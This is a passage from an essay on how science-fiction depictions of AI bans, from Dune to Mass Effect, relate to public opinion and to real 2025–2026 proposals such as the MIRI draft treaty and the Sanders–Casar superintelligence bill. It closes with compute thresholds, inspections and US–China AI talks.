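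Reed's remark is weaker evidence than Kaplan's story. It suggests that the film added to a worry Biden may already have had, and Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how easily AI can copy a voice. The film opened on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies and said that an executive order was on the way. Officials must have been working on the commitments well before the film came out. The order also banned no AI system, so even if the film influenced Biden, it didn't move him towards anything like the commandment in *Dune*.

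Both stories are also memorable because they are unusual, and nobody records the films that presidents watched without being influenced. J.M. Berger, who studies extremism, writes that of the enormous number of radical dystopian works, only a handful can be said to have influenced political outcomes. Tom Clancy's thrillers are another candidate, since Jones and Paris mention evidence from Daniel and Musgrave that the books shaped parts of American foreign policy under Reagan and his successor. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with drawing public attention to the issue.

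Fiction may also reach policymakers through campaigners and journalists. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter notes that researchers have rarely directly observed the link between popular culture and policy. She interviewed leading figures in the movement against autonomous weapons and attended its events. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she reports that Americans' support for a campaign to ban these weapons was the same whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or gave it a neutral description. But the name seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. A phrase from science fiction could help put a ban on the agenda without changing public support for it.

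### What polls ask about a ban

Polls show considerable support for restricting AI, but the results depend on the restriction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who want a pause with people who want a permanent ban. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

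In one survey, support was lower for a ban on machines that can feel. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pain. When asked whether governments should ban AI systems that have it, 31% agreed and 41% disagreed. But 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, while 31% disagreed. Some people apparently want companies to refrain from building these machines but don't want the law to require it. Dreksler and colleagues note that their result differs from the Sentience Institute's survey, in which 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

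A King's College London poll found that two-thirds of the British public want AI companies closely regulated even if this slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. *More fear than hope*, a set of slides by Simperl (2026), also reports majorities for slowing AI down to protect jobs. People who hold either view may still want AI to continue, so neither result measures support for a permanent ban.

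None of these polls reports whether people who favour a ban read or watch more science fiction. The closest is a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses it to study who wants legal requirements for AI. The paper analyses questions about whether people had recently come across AI in the media, discussed it with friends or looked for information about it, but not whether they had come across it in a film or a novel.

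### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested stories about lasting bans, as distinct from stories about dangerous machines. Their effects are hard to separate using existing fiction because most of the famous worlds have both a ban and dangerous machines. If readers of *Dune* or players of *Warhammer 40,000* favoured a real ban, it might be because they liked the fictional one or because the story made them more afraid of AI.

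An experiment could separate the two with four versions of one short story. In two versions, thinking machines attack the people who built them. In the other two, they serve faithfully, and people slowly stop thinking for themselves. One society in each pair then outlaws thinking machines for good, while the other keeps them under stricter control. All four versions follow the same character a century later, with the same job and the same family. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) used similar matching on a smaller scale. People read one of two matched sets of facts about an invented AI called Corion, then all read the same account of its workday.

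The researchers would assign the versions at random and give a control group an unrelated story. Another group could read factual articles about severe AI risks, as in the "Doomsday" condition of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). This would show whether fiction has any effect beyond that of a factual warning.

Afterwards, the researchers would have to ask separately about a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause until it is safe, and a ban on the AI that people already use. They should also ask whether a ban could work and whether advanced AI is inevitable, because a story might change those beliefs first. They should repeat the questions a month later, since an effect that disappears within days won't matter much to a legislature.

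The experiment would need far more people than Jones and Paris had. Suppose half the public already supports a ban and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase of five percentage points. They would need about 1,600 people to read a story with a ban and another 1,600 to read one without, or 800 for each of the four versions. Jones and Paris mostly had about a hundred people in each group, enough to detect only much larger changes.

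A short story may still be too weak a substitute for a long novel or a series that someone watches for years. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon discuss a related problem with experiments that simulate future technologies in *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), and suggest that researchers may need unconventional, immersive methods. For instance, participants could spend an afternoon as citizens of the invented society and vote on whether to license a new machine. Researchers could also give randomly chosen people free tickets to *Dune: Part Three* and survey them along with others who got none. But the film's published premise doesn't mention thinking machines, so it might not affect opinions about AI even if stories about bans do.

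The researchers would also have to decide what life under the ban is like, which could determine the result. If the character lives somewhere like Panga, with good food and a small, durable computer, readers may find a ban more attractive. If she works beside servitors on one of the Imperium's ships, readers may end up more worried about the ban than about the machines.

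## What can an imagined ban show about a real one?

A story about a ban might change readers' minds without giving them a good reason. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later invented dath ilan, complained about this in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he asked people to suppose that somebody built a very smart AI, they would bring up the nuclear war it led to in *The Terminator*. They didn't think the film was true, but they reasoned from it as if the war had really happened on another planet. Fictional evidence is an invented event that people treat as support for a belief about the world.

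Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, because a character with the most advanced equipment in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the hardware had never existed. He could only say that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with what Vinge expected to happen.

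In *Mass Effect*, the quarians attacked the geth first because the games' writers decided they would. The writers could have decided the opposite without changing anything about real machines. Players could easily miss this and conclude from the games that thinking machines will leave people alone if people leave them alone.

Yudkowsky also points out that stories don't contain probabilities. A forecaster can give a ban a 60% chance of lasting a century, but a novelist has to decide whether it does. He parodies the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. William Gibson may have thought the Turing police had an even chance of stopping Wintermute, but in the novel they had to succeed or fail.

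Referring to a story by its title can also hide how many separate guesses the story contains. Someone who asks whether banning AI would lead to a world like *Dune* is asking about an empire with no computers, a drug that lets people see the future, a monopoly on space travel and nobles who fight with knives. Yudkowsky thinks most of the work in thinking about the future is finding which possibilities deserve attention at all, and someone who starts from *Dune* skips that work.

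The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate how likely good stories are, which he calls good-story bias. For example, he thinks the sudden extinction of humanity, with no warning and no successors, may be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but it would be less fun to watch. *Battlestar Galactica* fits this pattern, because there would have been no series if the Cylon missile had destroyed the ship.

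### What a plot needs

When a ban is the centre of the plot, somebody usually has to break it, because a ban that holds gives a writer very little to work with. If the Turing police had arrested Case in his first week, *Neuromancer* would have had little story left. Bans last a long time in *Dune* and *Erewhon*, but both books are mainly about something else. The many broken bans in science fiction are therefore better evidence of what plots need than of how a real ban would fare.

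Plots can also make a ban look better than it would be. A world without computers leaves room for human heroes, since a duke with a reliable machine wouldn't need Thufir Hawat. In a 1993 essay, Vinge said that writers who tried seriously to extrapolate the future kept running into superhuman minds they couldn't portray. His later novels avoid this problem through their laws of physics, and a ban would work too. But readers also want starships and empires, so the author has to supply a substitute for computers. Herbert invented a drug that lets the Guild steer its ships, but a real society that gave up its computers couldn't count on finding an equivalent.

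The catastrophe that leads to the ban has to leave survivors, because if the machines had won, there would be no ban and probably no human characters. A reader of many such stories may come to expect a disaster to give everyone a clear warning and a second chance. That could make waiting seem safer than it is.

### A calculation with invented numbers

One more story about a failed ban should change a reader's mind very little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reader thinks real bans on AI are equally likely to be durable or fragile. Because failure makes a better plot, 95 in 100 stories would show the ban failing even if real bans were durable. If real bans were fragile, the figure would be 97 in 100, because authors might know a little about that fragility from history. Reading one more story in which the ban fails would then raise the reader's probability that real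 bans are fragile from 50% to about 50.5%.

The reader now finishes a novel in which the ban fails. The probability that real bans are fragile rises from 50% to 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.95), or about 50.5%. Reaching 60% would take twenty such novels, all written independently. But novelists read one another, so the twentieth novel should count for much less than the first.

Compare this with a real ban that failed. If real bans failed 20 times in 100 in the durable case and 60 times in 100 in the fragile one, a single failure would move the reader from 50% to 75%. The real failure counts for more because nobody selected it to be exciting. (A historian who wrote only about spectacular failures would bring the problem back.)

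Under the first set of numbers, a story in which the ban holds would change the probability more than one in which it fails. Stories in which it holds would make up 5 in 100 if real bans are durable and 3 in 100 if they are fragile, so one such story would raise the probability of durable bans to 62.5%. But this depends on a small difference between two guesses. If both figures were 4 in 100, the story would not be evidence either way, and there is no obvious reason why a novelist in 1965 or 1984 would have known how long a ban on AI would last.

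### Stories as a way to find questions

Defenders of science fiction can accept all of this, because they mostly don't claim that stories predict anything. Ed Finn founded a centre at Arizona State University that has commissioned stories about the near future since 2016. Finn (2025) argues in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* that such stories combine anticipation with empathy, because readers can feel what it might be like to live in a changed world. He also says that good science fiction imagines the traffic jam as well as the car, a line often quoted in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the magazine that published him.

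Researchers who study "design fiction" make a similar distinction. *Embodiment in 18th Century Depictions of Human-Machine Co-Creativity* discusses a novel by Dorothy Kilner about an intelligent hackney coach that can see and hear without any sense organs. The novel takes the coach for granted and explores what follows. This can help scientists decide what problem to solve, though it wouldn't help them build the coach. A novel about a ban can likewise help lawmakers decide what problem to solve.

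Under the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, a new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence," according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In *Mass Effect*, a mech protests because officials haven't heard its appeal. The scene raises the questions of whether a condemned machine might have feelings and who would decide, which the summary doesn't address. The game provides no evidence that a real machine would have feelings, but the agency would need to settle the question before it destroyed one.

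*Star Trek: Picard* raises two more questions that are worth asking even if nothing like its plot ever happens. Thad Riker dies because the android brain needed to treat him is banned, so someone drafting a ban might ask which medical uses need an exemption. Conspirators staged the attack on Mars, so a government that wants to act after an AI disaster should ask who will investigate the cause and whether the investigators would gain from a particular answer.

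Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) tried to make this kind of thinking more systematic in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, first published online in 2021. They wanted to close the gap between familiar stories, such as the killer robot, and what policymakers will soon have to deal with. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop to identify the most important themes, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works. A survey like theirs can reveal which subjects writers keep returning to and which they neglect, but it can't show that the popular ones are likely to happen.

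The defence has a limit, because planners don't have time to investigate every question a novel suggests. To choose well, they need some idea of what is likely, which fiction can't give them. They may end up spending their time on whatever was most dramatic. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* makes a similar point, that shared stories open up possibilities but also distract. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* notes that even technical papers occasionally mention Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*. A commissioned story may do better than a commercial one, since the people who pay for it can ask for a dull but important subject, though the story still has to interest readers.

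### Three real proposals

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. It says the ban should not be lifted without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably".

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in a shorter version for a 2026 conference.

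The bill Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 wasn't the first attempt at such a law. Two weeks earlier, Perrigo (2026) had reported on bills in both the United States and Britain in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

| | Most fictional bans | Statement on Superintelligence | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A war or an attack by machines | Possible harms, from lost jobs to extinction | The risk of human extinction | The risk of losing control of AI |
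| Scope | Thinking machines, loosely defined | Superintelligence | Large training runs and some research | Superintelligence and systems with traits that could lead to it |
| Duration | Forever | Until both conditions are met | Unlimited, though its drafters expect to lift it | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for other advanced AI |
| Verification | Hunters, priests or mutual suspicion | Not specified | Chip tracking, inspections and spying | A new federal agency |

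### Acting before a catastrophe

All three proposals are meant to prevent a disaster, so they most resemble the fictional bans in *Erewhon* and *Neuromancer*. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would never accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer that might run it, as well as those that could train another.

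Writers who begin with a machine war don't have to explain how a ban won political support. Without a catastrophe, such a law may be hard to pass. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Bostrom described the same difficulty in 2002 when discussing self-replicating nanomachines. He thought democracies would struggle to act before they had seen what was at stake, but that waiting to see it "might itself be the end".

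### A number in place of a mind

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't safely test for that, and nobody knows how much training would produce it, so the draft limits training. It prohibits any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and coalition officials must approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models released by 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about four times as many operations.

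A limit on the size of training runs is similar to Erewhon's 271-year rule. Both replace a hard question about minds with a number that officials can check. Neither number comes from an exact theory, and the drafters call their training thresholds guesses. The size of a training run, like a machine's age, is only loosely connected with the danger.

Erewhon's number has the advantage of never going out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, the need would fall 81-fold in four years, and a developer could get the results of a 10²⁴ run from about 1.2 × 10²². A limit on computing alone would soon do little to limit ability. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, just as the Erewhonians banned new inventions along with recent ones. Unlike the Erewhonian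 ban, it allows narrow AI such as the software in self-driving cars.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by what it can do, and they set a low threshold. Their definition includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research. If so, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The objection seems fair, although Congress could fix the problem by rewriting the definition.

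Casar has since suggested a shorter bill that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This would resemble the law in *Neuromancer*, but Gibson's agents have a particular machine to watch. In a real company, people and AI programs work on the next model together, so an inspector would have to decide how much of the work the AI may do before the company breaks the law.

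*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) may help explain why novelists have rarely explored this problem. It describes the genre as slow, even reluctant, to reflect machine learning, in which people make decisions at every stage of building a model. A fictional AI is usually a finished individual whom somebody can hide, arrest or kill. Most restrictions in the real proposals apply before such an individual exists.

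### How long is forever?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a pause rather than a permanent ban, because it sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues want it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their plan ends with the safe creation of superintelligence. Of the three proposals, only the bill contains a permanent ban, and a later Congress could repeal it.

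Writing an ending into a treaty is hard. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences and the environment. None of them specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. Finke sees a conflict between choosing an accurate condition and choosing one that is easy to check. Everyone can tell when ten years have passed, but that doesn't mean AI has become safe. An expert verdict on safety would be more accurate, but governments may disagree with the experts, and companies would have a strong motive to influence the verdict. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

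A treaty with no provision for ending it wouldn't be permanent either. Under the international law that Finke quotes, the parties to any treaty can end it if they all consent. In *Dune*, nobody can repeal the commandment by consent because it isn't an agreement between living people. A real government that wanted a ban to last ten thousand years would have nothing comparable to that commandment.

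A country could leave the draft treaty after twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. But it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips, and other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Leto II offers Duncan Idaho a similarly limited freedom. Finke prefers four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in that time and its rivals would want time to respond.

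### Chips, inspectors and rivals

Most of the draft treaty covers matters that hardly appear in the stories. It forbids anyone to keep the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full rated speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and longer in practice. To find larger collections, governments would follow the supply chain, look for unusual power consumption, use satellites and protect whistleblowers.

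The hunters in *The Algebraist* have a much harder job, since an AI there can pass for a gardener. *Mass Effect* comes closest to the draft treaty, because every AI in those games needs a blue box that inspectors can look for. Bostrom thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult to achieve for a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. Advanced AI currently needs chips that only a few large factories can make, an advantage few fictional enforcers have. Scher and colleagues warn that this advantage may not last if new methods need far less computing.

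Inspections depend on the consent of rivals. Under the draft, inspectors may make up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, which must open the site within 24 hours of a demand. But a council must first agree unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. On this wording, either could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The drafters expect both to rely on their own spies as well.

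If all else fails, the draft allows military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never signed. This is the American policy in *The Creator* with more safeguards. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and the council would review the strike afterwards. The film can't show how often such strikes would happen, but it does give the drafters reason to ask how a country that never signed would respond to knowing that it might be a target.

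Fictional worlds seldom show rivals negotiating about machines, but the United States and China have started to talk. In September 2026 they agreed on what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading because, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese announcement just calls it AI.

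EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments are also developing a channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents and plan to share methods for testing advanced models. Those who drafted the treaty had recommended hotlines between the two countries as an early step. In late November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. None of these agreements bans an AI system or lets either country inspect the other's chips.
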